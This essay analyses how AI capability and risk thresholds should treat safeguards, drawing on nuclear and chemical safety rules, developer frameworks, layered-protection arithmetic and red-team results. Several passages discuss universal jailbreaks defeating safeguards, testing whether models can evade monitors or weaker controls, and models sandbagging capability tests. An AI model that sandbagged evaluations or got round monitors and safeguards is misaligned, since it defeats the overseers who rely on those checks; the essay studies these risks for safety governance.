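A more basic objection is that capability alone does not cause harm. Raman and colleagues call it an imperfect proxy for risk, and they give an example that counts against their own rule. A novice's access to knowledge about weapons might be tolerable if the novice had almost no chance of obtaining the materials. Raman and colleagues still favour a conservative threshold because nobody has reliable estimates of that chance.

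How much this matters depends on what the developer measures. Raman and colleagues cite a 2024 review by NIST, the American standards agency, which found that frontier models matched experts with doctorates on some biology and chemistry questions but gave only limited help with carrying out an attack. Those models would have crossed a threshold based on knowledge, but not one based on practical help to an attacker, known as uplift. Uplift is therefore a better basis for a threshold than test scores, although it still leaves out how many people would attempt an attack.

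The rule may also seem unfair to careful developers. Suppose two companies have equally capable models, but one has spent heavily on safeguards and the other almost nothing. Both models cross the threshold, but Raman and colleagues think some crossings should lead to stronger risk management rather than an immediate halt. In those cases, the careful company gets credit afterwards, when it shows that its safeguards work and its rival cannot. If crossing the threshold means stopping, the careful company gets no credit for its safeguards, and both companies have a reason to test less thoroughly.

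In the Berkeley recommendations, Raman and colleagues suggest that strict capability thresholds for weapons could stall a model's development or deployment where good uplift studies exist. They also call intolerable risks "absolute" and see no benefit that could justify accepting them. But a capability that could help someone make weapons is often useful for other purposes. Raman and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers made simple modifications to a model designed to find new medicines, and it generated 40,000 toxic molecules in less than six hours, some of them predicted to be more toxic than known chemical weapons. A rule that banned any model capable of this after modification could ban a good deal of drug discovery. The case for stopping on capability alone seems weak for a hosted model with well-tested safeguards, but it is stronger for open weights, because the developer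 cannot keep its safeguards in place.

### A nuclear precedent

American regulators of hazardous facilities have long had to decide which protections an analyst may assume. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Preparation of Nonreactor Nuclear Facility Documented Safety Analysis* (2014) is a standard for contractors that handle radioactive material at places such as laboratories, processing plants and waste stores. Analysts first estimate the consequences of an accident without most safety controls. For material that escapes into the air, they usually calculate

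release = material at risk × damage ratio × airborne fraction × respirable fraction × leakpath factor.

The damage ratio is the share of the material that the accident affects. The airborne fraction is the share of that material that gets into the air, and the respirable fraction is the share of the airborne material that people can inhale. The leakpath factor is the share that then escapes filters and other confinement. Analysts must set the leakpath factor to 1 in the unmitigated calculation, just as a threshold on unmitigated capability sets ℓ to 1.

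They then estimate the radiation dose to a hypothetical person, usually standing at the site boundary, and compare it with 25 rem, roughly what an average American receives from natural sources in a lifetime. If the unmitigated dose exceeds 25 rem, the contractor must designate "safety class" controls, the category that protects the public from radioactive releases. If it is between 5 and 25 rem, the contractor should consider these controls and explain its decision. The analysts then repeat the calculation with the chosen controls in place. Unless those controls prevent the release altogether, the analysts must show that the dose falls below 25 rem.

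A hypothetical fire shows why the order matters. Without filters, it would cause a dose of 200 rem at the boundary. The ventilation filters let through one part in 1,000, so the dose is 0.2 rem when they work. An analyst who started from 0.2 rem would see no need for a safety class control and would treat the filters as ordinary equipment. An analyst who started from 200 rem would find that the public depends on some control such as those filters, and the contractor would then have to show that it works. The U.S. Department of Energy gives a similar reason for excluding workplace rules, such as limits on combustible material, from the first calculation. It warns that counting them there would "circumvent the control selection process".

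The size of the dose triggers this requirement even when analysts rank the accident as extremely unlikely. They do not have to calculate a dose that will clearly be far above 25 rem, because they already know they need controls. A developer that cannot rule out that its model is dangerous could reasonably do the same and move straight to the safeguards.

The nuclear method does, however, let analysts count some protections. They may count a passive barrier, such as a container, if they can show that it would survive the accident. They may also count a limit on how much radioactive material the facility holds, if the contractor makes that limit a formal safety control. If a passive barrier prevents serious consequences in the first calculation, the contractor must classify it as a safety control too. A similar rule for AI would let a developer count some protections from the start if it tested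 and maintained them as essential.

The precedent does not support a ban based on unmitigated danger. The department uses 25 rem to decide which controls a facility needs, and describes it as "not a safety standard" because it does not mark a dose as acceptable or unacceptable. Under the standard, an existing facility that cannot get the *mitigated* dose below 25 rem does not automatically have to close. The contractor must report the accidents concerned, its planned improvements and its reasons for thinking the risk acceptable. The Seoul commitments are stricter on paper, since they rule out deployment when no mitigation is sufficient.

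### Passive and active protection in the chemical industry

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates plants that hold large quantities of listed toxic or flammable substances. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Chemical Accident Prevention Provisions* (2011), the operator must work out how far a worst-case release could travel at dangerous levels. For a toxic gas, the operator must assume that the vessel's contents escape within ten minutes. For a liquid, the operator must assume an instant spill that spreads until the pool is one centimetre deep. The operator must also assume unfavourable weather, with a light wind that disperses the substance slowly.

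Operators may count passive mitigation in this calculation, meaning equipment that works "without human, mechanical, or other energy input", provided it can withstand the event that causes the release. They may not count active mitigation, which needs a person, a machine or a power supply. A hypothetical spill of 10 cubic metres would cover 1,000 square metres at a depth of one centimetre. A wall that confined it to 50 square metres would cut the rate of evaporation by a factor of about 20, and the operator could count the full reduction. In the worst case, operators may not count a chlorine scrubber, which removes the gas from the air, even if its designers intended it to keep any dangerous release on site. The EPA's *Active mitigation systems (e.g., scrubbers) and alternative release scenarios* confirms this for a wastewater plant.

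The scrubber does count in a second calculation. Operators must also analyse alternative scenarios that are more likely than the worst case, such as a split hose, and there the Code of Federal Regulations lets them include active systems that would still function. The worst-case distance has a separate use, because it helps to decide how heavily the EPA regulates the plant. To qualify for the lightest programme, an operator must show that the worst-case release would not reach the nearest place where the public might be, among other conditions. It cannot buy its way into that programme with a scrubber. (The agency has amended these rules since 2011, and the EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) proposes further changes, including to the provisions on safer technology.)

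The American nuclear rule does not let analysts count passive filtration that reduces how much material leaks from a building, whereas the American chemical rule lets operators count any passive system that would survive the accident. Both rules require considering whether a protection would still work in the accident under study, and this test applies to AI better than the distinction between passive and active protection. Refusal training seems passive because it is part of the model and nobody has to operate it, but it fails in a successful jailbreak. Filters that run alongside the model and staff who review suspicious accounts are active protections. Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start is the closest equivalent to building a wall around a tank or keeping less of the chemical on site. Even then, the developer would need to show that an attacker could not add that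 knowledge to the model in the planned release.

### Where the comparison fails

Both rules deal with accidents. The U.S. Department of Energy tells nuclear analysts to consider a wide range of motives "short of intent to cause harm" when they judge whether a chain of human errors is plausible. The chemical rule defines an accidental release as an unanticipated emission. But someone who misuses AI intends the harm and can study the safeguard before choosing how to attack it. A red team cannot test a refusal the way an engineer tests whether a container survives a fall from a known height, because the next attacker may use a method that nobody has tried.

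Attackers also undermine the usual reasoning about layers of protection, which assumes that the layers fail independently. In one simple method that the department describes, analysts assign a probability of 0.01 to an independent equipment failure, so two such controls would fail together once in 10,000 demands. But an attacker can look for one prompt that defeats both a model's refusals and its filter. If the attacker finds and publishes one, both layers fail for everyone who copies it. This strengthens the case for leaving safeguards out of the first measurement, and makes it harder to decide that any safeguard has passed a survival test and deserves credit.

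A nuclear contractor's estimate of the unmitigated dose is likely to be too high, because the contractor knows how much material it has and deliberately uses high values for the quantity and the fraction that escapes. An AI developer's estimate of capability may be too low, because its evaluators may not have elicited everything the model can do. A chemical operator has good grounds for lighter regulation if its worst-case release would not reach the nearest houses. A score just below a capability threshold does not give an AI developer comparable grounds, so the developer needs a margin below the threshold to allow for what its evaluators may have missed.

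## The argument for counting safeguards, and designs that use both steps

A threshold that ignores safeguards, with a margin below it for capabilities that evaluations miss, will hold back some models that would have done no harm. This also prevents beneficial uses because, as OpenAI notes of cybersecurity, the skills behind an attack also help to protect vulnerable systems. If a filter can separate the two uses, a rule that ignores the filter sacrifices those benefits without reducing harm.

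### The threshold should follow the harm

The case for counting safeguards begins with the claim that thresholds should track expected harm, because they exist to prevent harm. Expected harm depends partly on safeguards. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies setting capability thresholds mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, and paid less attention to how likely that was. They argue that this can make thresholds too strict.

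The invented example shows how much is at stake. With 50 attempts a year and a tolerance T of 1 in 10,000, a threshold that ignores safeguards falls at the point where the model adds 2 in a million to each attempt's chance of success. Now count a safeguard that denies the model's help to 99 of every 100 attempts. If N is the number of attempts and b is the share that the safeguard stops, the threshold becomes

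c* = T ÷ [N × (1 − b)] = 0.0001 ÷ (50 × 0.01) = 0.0002,

or 2 in 10,000. The threshold has moved a hundredfold. The invented model, which adds 1 in 10,000, exceeds the stricter threshold by a factor of 50 but reaches only half of the looser one.

The looser threshold depends heavily on b. If the safeguard stops 98 per cent of attempts instead of 99, the threshold should be half as high. If a developer builds a model exactly at 2 in 10,000 and then learns that its safeguard stops only 90 per cent of attempts, the residual risk is 10 T. If the same model is stolen and run without any safeguards, the risk is 100 T. Even if the safeguard otherwise stops 99 per cent of attempts, a 1 per cent chance that it fails completely for the year raises the expected risk to about 2 T. A model at the stricter threshold could lose every safeguard and still be within the tolerance.

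The argument is right about the purpose of a threshold. Whether a developer should claim the full hundredfold reduction in risk depends on how well it knows b. Developers will usually have a less reliable estimate of b than they would like.

### Credit for safeguards rewards building them

If a regulator sets an acceptable level of risk and lets the company decide how to meet it, the company has a reason to look for cheaper and more effective safeguards. Koessler and colleagues count this among the main advantages of risk thresholds. A regulator that prescribes particular safeguards may lock in measures that soon become outdated.

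But the company is rewarded for a low estimate of risk, which it can get without building a good safeguard. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that companies could exploit the subjectivity of risk estimation to reach the answer they want. They suggest that regulators check the estimates, require outside assessors, or have companies split a risk into stages and ask different people to estimate each. For a biological attack, the stages might be ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Someone who estimates only one stage cannot easily tell what answer would get the model approved.

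Splitting the work among assessors helps less if they all err in the same direction. Suppose the estimated risk is the product of five numbers, and each assessor sets one of them a fifth too low. The product falls to about a third of its correct value (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), although nobody has made a large error. A regulator would need a lot of expertise to catch this, because it would have to review each company's reasoning case by case and perhaps produce its own estimates.

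### Some harms exist only in the system as used

Raman and colleagues would leave guardrails out of some thresholds because attackers can get past them, but several of their own thresholds make sense only for a system with its safeguards in place. One of their thresholds for toxic content is based on behaviour, since it applies when a model "complies with requests for generating illegal toxic content". Almost any fluent language model can write an incitement to violence, so a threshold based on that ability would catch nearly all of them. Models differ in whether they will do it when asked, and refusal training changes this. A second threshold for toxic content is based on results, such as outputs with a strong link to large-scale physical violence.

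Their threshold for discrimination combines bias test results outside accepted industry standards with a substantial disparity in outcomes. They also recommend regular audits that compare outcomes between demographic groups, and say that a ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 typically indicates little disparity. For example, a hypothetical lender's AI system might approve 60 per cent of applicants from one group and 42 per cent from another, a ratio of 0.7. If the lender corrects the system and the second group's approval rate rises to 54 per cent, the ratio becomes 0.9. An evaluator with only the underlying language model could not calculate either ratio, because the model has no approval rate until someone connects it to loan applications and a lending policy.

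Removing the mitigations would also produce an odd measurement of discrimination. Raman and colleagues point out that developers can deliberately introduce a bias to offset historic bias in the training data. An evaluator who removed that correction would measure discrimination by a system that nobody uses.

The threshold for job losses goes further still, since it counts basic income plans, which a developer could hardly provide. An unchanged model could cross this threshold if a parliament abolished a basic income. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a risk threshold could instead be limited to direct effects, and their example of such a rule would exclude harm to workers displaced by AI.

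These cases show that a single rule about safeguards cannot cover every kind of harm, but they give little support to counting safeguards in a weapons threshold. A lender can audit its decisions every quarter and correct a disparity it missed, but nobody can undo a successful biological attack. Attackers will also look for gaps in the safeguards.

### Risk thresholds in principle, capability thresholds in practice

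Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI make the most developed case for basing decisions on risk, but they end with a compromise. They want companies to define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. In their view, a risk threshold limits the right quantity, but capability test results are much less uncertain than risk estimates.

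Besides rewarding innovation, a risk threshold lets a company measure different dangers in a common unit. For example, the company can limit the expected deaths from cyberattacks and from biological attacks to the same number. If it sets each capability threshold separately, it may tolerate far more risk in one area than in the other without noticing. Koessler and colleagues concede that risk estimates would provide a common unit even without a threshold. A threshold also commits the company to a limit in advance, which matters because a company that has just spent heavily on training a model has a strong incentive to conclude that whatever risk it finds is acceptable.

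The main objection is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. There are few past incidents to learn from, and neither companies nor governments have enough information to do the calculation well alone. Companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments have the intelligence on malicious groups and on society's weak points.

Another objection is that AI models, like electricity, have so many uses that developers cannot foresee all the consequences or fairly be held responsible for them. Koessler and colleagues accept the concern but think it calls for limiting which effects count. They find a risk threshold most justified when a single event could cause large-scale harm and no downstream developer can be held accountable instead.

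Somebody also has to decide how much risk is acceptable, which involves judgements about the value of a life, the interests of future generations and how cautious to be under uncertainty. Companies already make these judgements implicitly whenever they release a model. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate people to make them.

To derive a capability threshold, a company first sets a risk threshold. It then builds risk models, which map the paths from a risk factor, such as an AI system's knowledge of biology, to a harm, such as deaths. Mapping every path isn't feasible, so Koessler and colleagues suggest starting with a few important scenarios. The company uses the risk models to identify the capability level at which the risk would become unacceptable without safety measures, and the measures that would make it acceptable again. That level becomes the capability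 threshold, and the company applies the measures when a system crosses it.

In the invented example, this procedure keeps the threshold at 2 in a million and requires safeguards once a model crosses it, rather than raising the threshold to 2 in 10,000. So even a method that starts from risk ends with a threshold that doesn't account for safeguards, and the developer gets credit for them only after the model crosses it.

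Koessler and colleagues add that, until estimates improve, risk thresholds should inform decisions without determining them. If a model exceeded a risk threshold, the company might have to run further tests or notify its board or a regulator, which could have the power to veto the release. They would also let a company keep a capability threshold that seems too lax given its risk estimates, if the capability brings substantial benefits or the company has good reason to distrust the estimates. This last allowance seems too generous, because a company can nearly always find a reason to distrust an unwelcome estimate, and risk thresholds are meant partly to prevent that kind of reasoning. It would be safer to use uncertain estimates to tighten capability thresholds but not to loosen them.

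### Thresholds set on the safeguarded model

Two companies have tried the more direct approach of testing the model with its safeguards on and setting a limit on the result. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rated models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. Each model received one rating before mitigations and another after. OpenAI could deploy a model only if its post-mitigation rating was medium or below, and could develop it further only if that rating was high or below.

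The pre-mitigation rating was meant to guide the work on mitigations, and a rating of high or critical required OpenAI to tailor its security to prevent theft of the model. But whether OpenAI could release the model depended on the rating after mitigations. It planned to obtain both ratings by running the same evaluations on different versions of the model.

Those ratings described capabilities. For example, a model rated high for weapons could help an expert develop a new kind of threat, or give anyone with basic training meaningfully better help in creating a known one. A model that refuses to answer will do badly on a test of such abilities even if it has them, so a low rating after mitigations might reflect only refusals that a new jailbreak would undo.

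Rerunning the test can also give a developer too little credit. Staff who watch for suspicious accounts, check customers' identities and ban abusers may prevent a good deal of harm, but their work doesn't change how the model answers test questions.

In the April 2025 version of the framework, OpenAI called this method a "flawed approach" and replaced it with a separate assessment of how well each safeguard works. It did not explain the flaw in detail, but it stated that reducing risk "generally does not require reducing capability". The 2023 ratings had blurred the distinction between risk and capability by expressing both in the same four grades.

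xAI, the developer of the Grok models, took a different measurement. Its framework set limits on how often a model answers dangerous requests. This is a better test of a safeguarded model than a repeated capability test, because it measures a behaviour and does not present the result as a capability. Its weakness is that it leaves out how useful the answers are. With an invented limit of 1 answer in 20, a weak model that answers 1 dangerous request in 10 with material from a school textbook would fail. A strong model that answers 1 in 25 with expert guidance would pass.

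People can also ask more than once. If each request has an independent 1 in 20 chance of getting an answer, someone who tries 20 differently worded requests has a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one. Even if every attacker in the running example could ask only once, a safeguard that let through 1 request in 20 would leave a risk of 2.5 T. The acceptable answer rate has to fall as the model becomes more capable. If it stayed fixed, successive models could become far more dangerous while still meeting it.

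### A trigger based on capability and a permit based on safeguards

A two-step design, in which a capability threshold triggers the safeguards and a separate standard permits release, can provide that link.

OpenAI has used this design since April 2025. A model that reaches the High threshold in biology or cybersecurity needs sufficient safeguards before outside customers get it. A model that reaches Critical also needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. OpenAI says it will start work on the safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding.

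For the permit, OpenAI's staff list the plausible ways the planned deployment could lead to severe harm and match each one with safeguards. They then report how well those safeguards work, what risk remains and what they are unsure about. The company's Safety Advisory Group can recommend deployment, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate, in which case it can propose stronger ones or different deployment conditions.

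OpenAI's April 2025 framework set no safeguard standard for models at the Critical level and required the company to halt further development until it had specified one. Without a standard for the second step, a capability threshold becomes a ban on further development. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, and was already rewriting it when it placed Astra there in September 2026.

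SaferAI, a French non-profit organisation, makes the connection between the steps explicit by pairing two kinds of indicator. A risk indicator measures the danger, for example through a score on a capability test, and a control indicator measures the strength of the safeguards. When the risk indicator reaches a set level, the control indicator must reach a corresponding level to keep the overall risk within the tolerance. In the invented example, a set of pairs might look like this:

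| What the model adds to each attempt's chance of success, without safeguards | Highest unprotected risk in the tier | Share of attempts that safeguards must stop |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 in a million | T | None |
| Up to 2 in 100,000 | 10 T | 90% |
| Up to 2 in 10,000 | 100 T | 99% |
| Up to 2 in 1,000 | 1,000 T | 99.9% |

The invented model adds 1 in 10,000, which puts it in the third tier. Its developer must therefore stop 99 per cent of attempts, although stopping 98 per cent would bring the risk down to T. This excess arises because the tiers are few and broad. More tiers would reduce it but would require more precise measurements, and evaluators may be unable to tell a model that adds 1 in 10,000 from one that adds 2 in 10,000.

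With perfect measurements and enough tiers, the pairs would allow the same releases as a single threshold that counts safeguards, since both require that risk not exceed T. The two designs differ in what the developer has on record when something goes wrong. Suppose that six months after release, an attacker publishes a jailbreak that defeats the filter. A developer that measured the model's capability separately knows at once that its exposure has risen to 50 T. One that has only a combined estimate of 0.5 T must start testing again while the model is in use.

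The two-step design also addresses most of the argument for counting safeguards. A developer can release a very capable model if its safeguards are good enough, so it has a reason to improve them. The design still depends on a sound test of whether the safeguards are sufficient, and a developer can defeat the design by making that test vague.

### Requiring safeguards before the next model exists

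In most two-step designs, a developer builds a model, tests it and then protects it. OpenAI has proposed that the industry secure some of the protection first. OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman published *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November 2026. It calls for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. It argues that even a system designed to act as people intend could be difficult to control if it greatly exceeded their understanding.

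The proposal has two parts, according to the Greek news site Infocom. Shared safety standards would limit how far AI may surpass human abilities, and this limit could change as confidence in safety techniques grows and as human abilities develop. Developers would also have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards each time their models were about to cross a set capability threshold. The limit applies to capability but would depend partly on safeguards, much as c* rises with b in the invented example. It would therefore have the same weakness as c*, since developers would set it too high if they overrated their safety techniques.

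The first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor what a model is doing. OpenAI chose it because the company has found that more capable models are harder to monitor. The proposal builds on a 22 November essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. According to the Turkish broadcaster A News, Pachocki wanted developers to agree on shared measures of progress and on what improvements in monitoring each threshold would require.

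To decide when a model has reached a threshold, OpenAI favours a measure called perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. For a text of n tokens, to which the model assigns probabilities p₁ to pₙ in turn, it is

perplexity = exp[−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n].

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 in 8 would have a perplexity of 8, and a better model would have a lower one. A filter that runs alongside the model doesn't change its perplexity, so safeguards would have little effect on this trigger. Developers can also forecast perplexity fairly well from the computing power and data they plan to use, which matters if they must meet a condition before building the model.

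However, perplexity is an even less direct measure of danger than a capability test. Developers could remove texts on dangerous biology from a model's training data and barely change its perplexity on ordinary writing. According to Infocom, citing TechCrunch, Pachocki himself accepts that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Comparison is hard partly because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models assign the same probability to a passage, and the natural logarithm of that probability is −2,000. If one model divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, their perplexities are about 7.4 and 5.0, although neither predicts the passage better. OpenAI has published the trend in its models' perplexity, but outsiders cannot verify the figures because they come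 from its internal code.

A developer also cannot test safeguards on a model that does not yet exist, so it would have to test them on the current model and argue that they will work on the next one. OpenAI's own finding about monitoring is a reason to doubt such arguments. The developer could reduce this problem by pausing training at intervals to retest the safeguards on the partly trained model.

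OpenAI says common standards would let developers be careful without falling behind their rivals, and cites the competitive disadvantage of pausing work on its most capable models in September 2026. It does not say how anyone would enforce the limits or what role governments would play. Unless someone else enforces them, each company would judge for itself whether its safeguards were sufficient, as it already does under the Seoul commitments.

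## How much a safeguard should count

A developer that judges its own safeguards needs a value for b, the share of attempts they stop. In the invented example, stopping 99 per cent of attempts leaves a risk of half of T, while stopping 90 per cent leaves five times T. The developer may release the model at 99 per cent but not at 90. Both safeguards would look strong in a demonstration, so the developer needs evidence that can distinguish them. The kind of evidence needed depends on how the safeguard is supposed to work.

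### Three claims and the evidence for each

OpenAI sorts its safeguards against malicious users by the claim they support. A robustness claim is that users cannot get dangerous help, for example because the model refuses and withstands jailbreaks. A usage-monitoring claim is that some users will get help, but the company will stop them before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale. A trust-based access claim is that the people who can use the model will not misuse it. OpenAI's staff choose how to measure each safeguard and what level it has to reach.

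The main evidence for robustness is red-teaming, with success measured against the resources the attackers used. OpenAI also lists the number of jailbreaks found in earlier releases, the results of public bounties, and scores on jailbreak benchmarks. These are harder to interpret. If nobody claims a bounty, the safeguards may be strong or the prize may be too small.

To decide how much monitoring should count, a developer has to know what share of harmful use its monitors detect, how many of their alarms are false, and how quickly staff act on them. Suppose 10 million people use a model, 50 of them are planning an attack, and a monitor flags 95 per cent of the attackers and 1 in 1,000 of everyone else. It will flag 47 or 48 attackers and about 10,000 innocent users, so about 1 in 200 flagged users is an attacker. If staff cannot review all these cases before the attackers have what they need,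 monitoring will stop fewer than 95 per cent of attempts.

There is less evidence that trust-based access works. The only test OpenAI lists is to release the model to gradually wider groups and watch carefully for abuse. That would catch a careless attacker, but a patient one could behave well until the company stopped watching so closely.

OpenAI uses a different set of claims for harm that a model might cause without a malicious user. A developer might claim that the model cannot carry out the harm alone, that it reliably acts on human values or instructions, that overseers would catch it, or that it lacks the necessary access. To test the overseers, red-teamers can train a deliberately hostile agent and see whether the monitors detect it. OpenAI also proposes "canary evaluations", in which testers check whether a model can get past weaker versions of the real controls. If it can, the developer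 has some warning before the real controls fail. The claim that a model cannot carry out the harm alone depends on capability tests, and a low score on those is weak evidence if the model may be sandbagging.

OpenAI's rule lets a single claim cover a route to severe harm if the claim is strong enough. If that claim fails, a developer relying on it alone has no other claim to fall back on. Using several claims helps only if they fail independently.

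### Multiplying the layers

Chemical engineers decide how much a safeguard should count by using layer of protection analysis. This method gives each layer partial credit, whereas the American worst-case rule for chemical plants gives active protection none. Engineers first estimate how often something will go wrong, such as a loss of cooling in a reactor. They then list the layers that could stop it from becoming an accident and estimate each layer's chance of failing when needed. Multiplying the initial frequency by these probabilities gives an expected accident frequency, which they compare with the frequency they are willing to tolerate.

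Suppose cooling fails once in ten years. An operator who hears the alarm fails to respond correctly 1 time in 10, the automatic shutdown fails 1 time in 100, and so does the relief valve. The expected frequency of an accident is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001 a year,

or once in a million years. Engineers may multiply in this way only if the layers are independent of each other and of the original fault. If the alarm and the shutdown take their readings from the same sensor, one broken sensor can disable both, and engineers should not give full credit for two layers.

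An AI developer might have refusal training, a filter and a team that reviews suspicious accounts. If each fails 1 time in 10 and the failures are independent, all three fail together 1 time in 1,000. In the running example, that would leave a risk of only 0.05 T. Now add a 5 per cent chance that a single event, such as the theft of the model's weights, defeats all three. The chance that nothing stops an attempt becomes

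0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1³ ≈ 0.051,

or about 5.1 per cent. The risk is now about 2.5 T, and nearly all of it comes from the shared failure.

A fourth layer that also fails independently 1 time in 10 would reduce the total only from 5.10 to 5.01 per cent. Halving the chance of the shared failure would reduce the total to about 2.6 per cent. The developer would do better to improve its security, or to build layers that have less in common, than to add another filter of the same kind.

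Layers can also fail together without a single event causing it. Suppose 1 attacker in 10 is skilled enough to defeat all three layers, and the other nine cannot defeat any. All three layers then fail together 1 time in 10, because the same people get past each of them. A developer that tested the layers one at a time would find that each fails 1 time in 10, and might multiply those rates to conclude that all three fail together 1 time in 1,000. That would put the risk at 0.05 T when it is actually 5 T. Developers should therefore test the whole set of safeguards against the same attackers, and treat a product of separate failure rates as a best case.

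### Telling 90 per cent from 99

Suppose a developer does test the whole set by recruiting people who resemble the attackers and having each make one full attempt to get the model's help. If 29 people try and all fail, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that its safeguards stop more than 90 per cent of attempts. To show with the same confidence that they stop more than 98 per cent, as the tolerance requires, it would need 149 failures in a row, and for 99 per cent it would need 299.

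*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) counts an effort as a misuse attempt only if a person spends more than two weeks on it. At two weeks each, 299 attempts would take one person more than eleven years. A company could manage that by hiring many people at once, but the result would apply only to those people and the attacks known at the time.

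The calculation also assumes that the red team never succeeds, and government testers have so far always succeeded.

### What expert attackers have found

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published on 18 December 2025 (*Frontier AI Trends report factsheet*, 2025), draws on two years of testing and covers models released up to October 2025. The institute's staff pose as attackers and try to get answers that a company's policies forbid. They found a universal jailbreak, an attack that works across a range of harmful requests, in every system they tested. The answers they got this way were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

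The effort needed to defeat safeguards has risen, at least for some systems. The institute compared two leading models released six months apart, using requests related to biological misuse. An expert defeated the earlier model's safeguards in 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public. The later model required a new attack that took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long. The institute expects a novice would take far longer.

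At an illustrative rate of $150 an hour, seven hours of the expert's time would cost about $1,050, compared with $25 for the ten-minute attack. Clymer and colleagues define a novice attacker as someone with less than $30,000 to spend, so the price alone would not rule out hiring the expert. The attacker would still have to find an expert willing to help, and nobody has measured how hard that is.

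The improvement is also uneven. Some recent systems fell to basic attacks that anyone can find, and safeguards on the same model were often much weaker outside biology. The UK AI Security Institute saw little progress for open-weight models. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. In data from a public competition, capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in models' resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). The institute attributes most of the difference to how much effort companies put into their defences, so a developer cannot assume that its next model will have stronger safeguards because it is more capable.

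The tests may also overstate the risk. The institute measured whether a model complied with harmful requests, and it cautions that compliance does not show whether a novice could have used the answers. A jailbroken model may confidently give a wrong answer.

These results make it hard to believe that any safeguard will stop nearly all attempts indefinitely. The institute makes a more modest case for safeguards, which is that strong defences on the leading systems can delay the point at which dangerous help becomes cheap and widely available, giving society time to prepare. A developer that accepts this view should put an expiry date on its value for b.

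### From hours to risk

Red-teamers report hours of effort, but the release decision requires a probability. Clymer and colleagues, who include staff of the UK AI Security Institute, propose a way to convert those hours into a probability in a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, separates two kinds of safety case for misuse. In the first, the developer argues that the model lacks the dangerous ability. In the second, the developer accepts that the model has the ability and argues that the mitigations prevent its misuse. Clymer and colleagues' example is of the second kind.

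The hypothetical developer starts with a set of harmful requests that experts consider representative of the route to harm. Each red-teamer tries to get the requests answered, and graders score each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unprotected model would give. This produces a curve for each red-teamer showing how many requests they got answered in a given amount of time. When a red-teamer would have been banned, the developer tells them and adds a penalty to their hours, because actually banning the account would waste their time. A separate team estimates the penalty by trying to get round the identity checks.

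The developer then calculates the expected harm a year:

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

Here a is the number of attempts a year, and D is the expected damage from a successful one. The function f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t. The developer calculates the expected annual damage with the safeguarded model and without any AI assistant, then subtracts the second from the first. If the difference is below the threshold, the developer may deploy the model.

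Safeguards enter the calculation as delay. If someone makes Q requests a day, then r requests take r/Q days with an unprotected model. Let E(r) be the extra time needed to get past the safeguards for those requests. The model assumes that

p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q),

so the attacker reaches the same chance of success, only later. Safeguards reduce harm because some people give up before then.

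In a simplified version for the running example, the risk depends heavily on attackers' patience. Suppose the model gives attackers no help until they get past the safeguards and full help afterwards. Suppose also that the extra time attackers will tolerate follows an exponential distribution with a mean of four weeks. If the safeguards add a delay of E weeks, the share of attackers who persist is e^(−E/4). A delay of 9.2 weeks stops 90 per cent of them, and 18.4 weeks stops 99 per cent. But if the mean is really eight weeks, a delay of 18.4 weeks stops only 90 per cent, and the risk is 5 T instead of 0.5 T, even though the red-team results are the same.

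A red team can estimate E, at least for the attacks it tries, but not how patient people who want to commit mass murder would be. Current tests therefore cannot distinguish a safeguard that stops 90 per cent of attempts from one that stops 99 per cent without relying heavily on expert judgement. Even if attackers' patience averaged four weeks, a single attack that took a novice 20 times as long as the institute's expert would require about 140 hours, or three and a half working weeks. This delay would stop only 58 per cent of attempts and leave about 21 T. The developer would then need bans and quick repairs that forced attackers to start again.

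The speed of repair therefore deserves as much attention as a safeguard's strength. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer keeps red-teaming after release and corrects any dangerous deployment within one month. They simulate, with illustrative settings, a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes all the safeguards useless. In the simulation, the risk takes three months to pass the threshold, so one month is quick enough. The risk rises slowly because an attack takes a long time to prepare, and someone who has the model's full help for only a few weeks may not be able to finish.

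The running example has no such delay. If safeguards normally leave 0.5 T and a complete failure raises the yearly rate to 50 T at once, the average over the year stays within T only if complete failure lasts fewer than four days. Whether a month is safe depends on how long an attack takes, which depends partly on the weapon. Clymer and colleagues accept that their approach is hard to justify where an attacker could do great damage with a few requests or in a few days.

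They call their calculation a "toy model" with highly uncertain parameters. They say that some of its assumptions are false but that a developer can make them all conservative. One is that attempts are independent, which would not hold if attackers shared a jailbreak. They also assume that the model behaves the same in testing as in real use. For several steps in the argument, the only evidence they list is expert assessment. Still, the calculation has a practical advantage over a bare statement that the safeguards are adequate, because a critic can change one number and see whether the conclusion holds.

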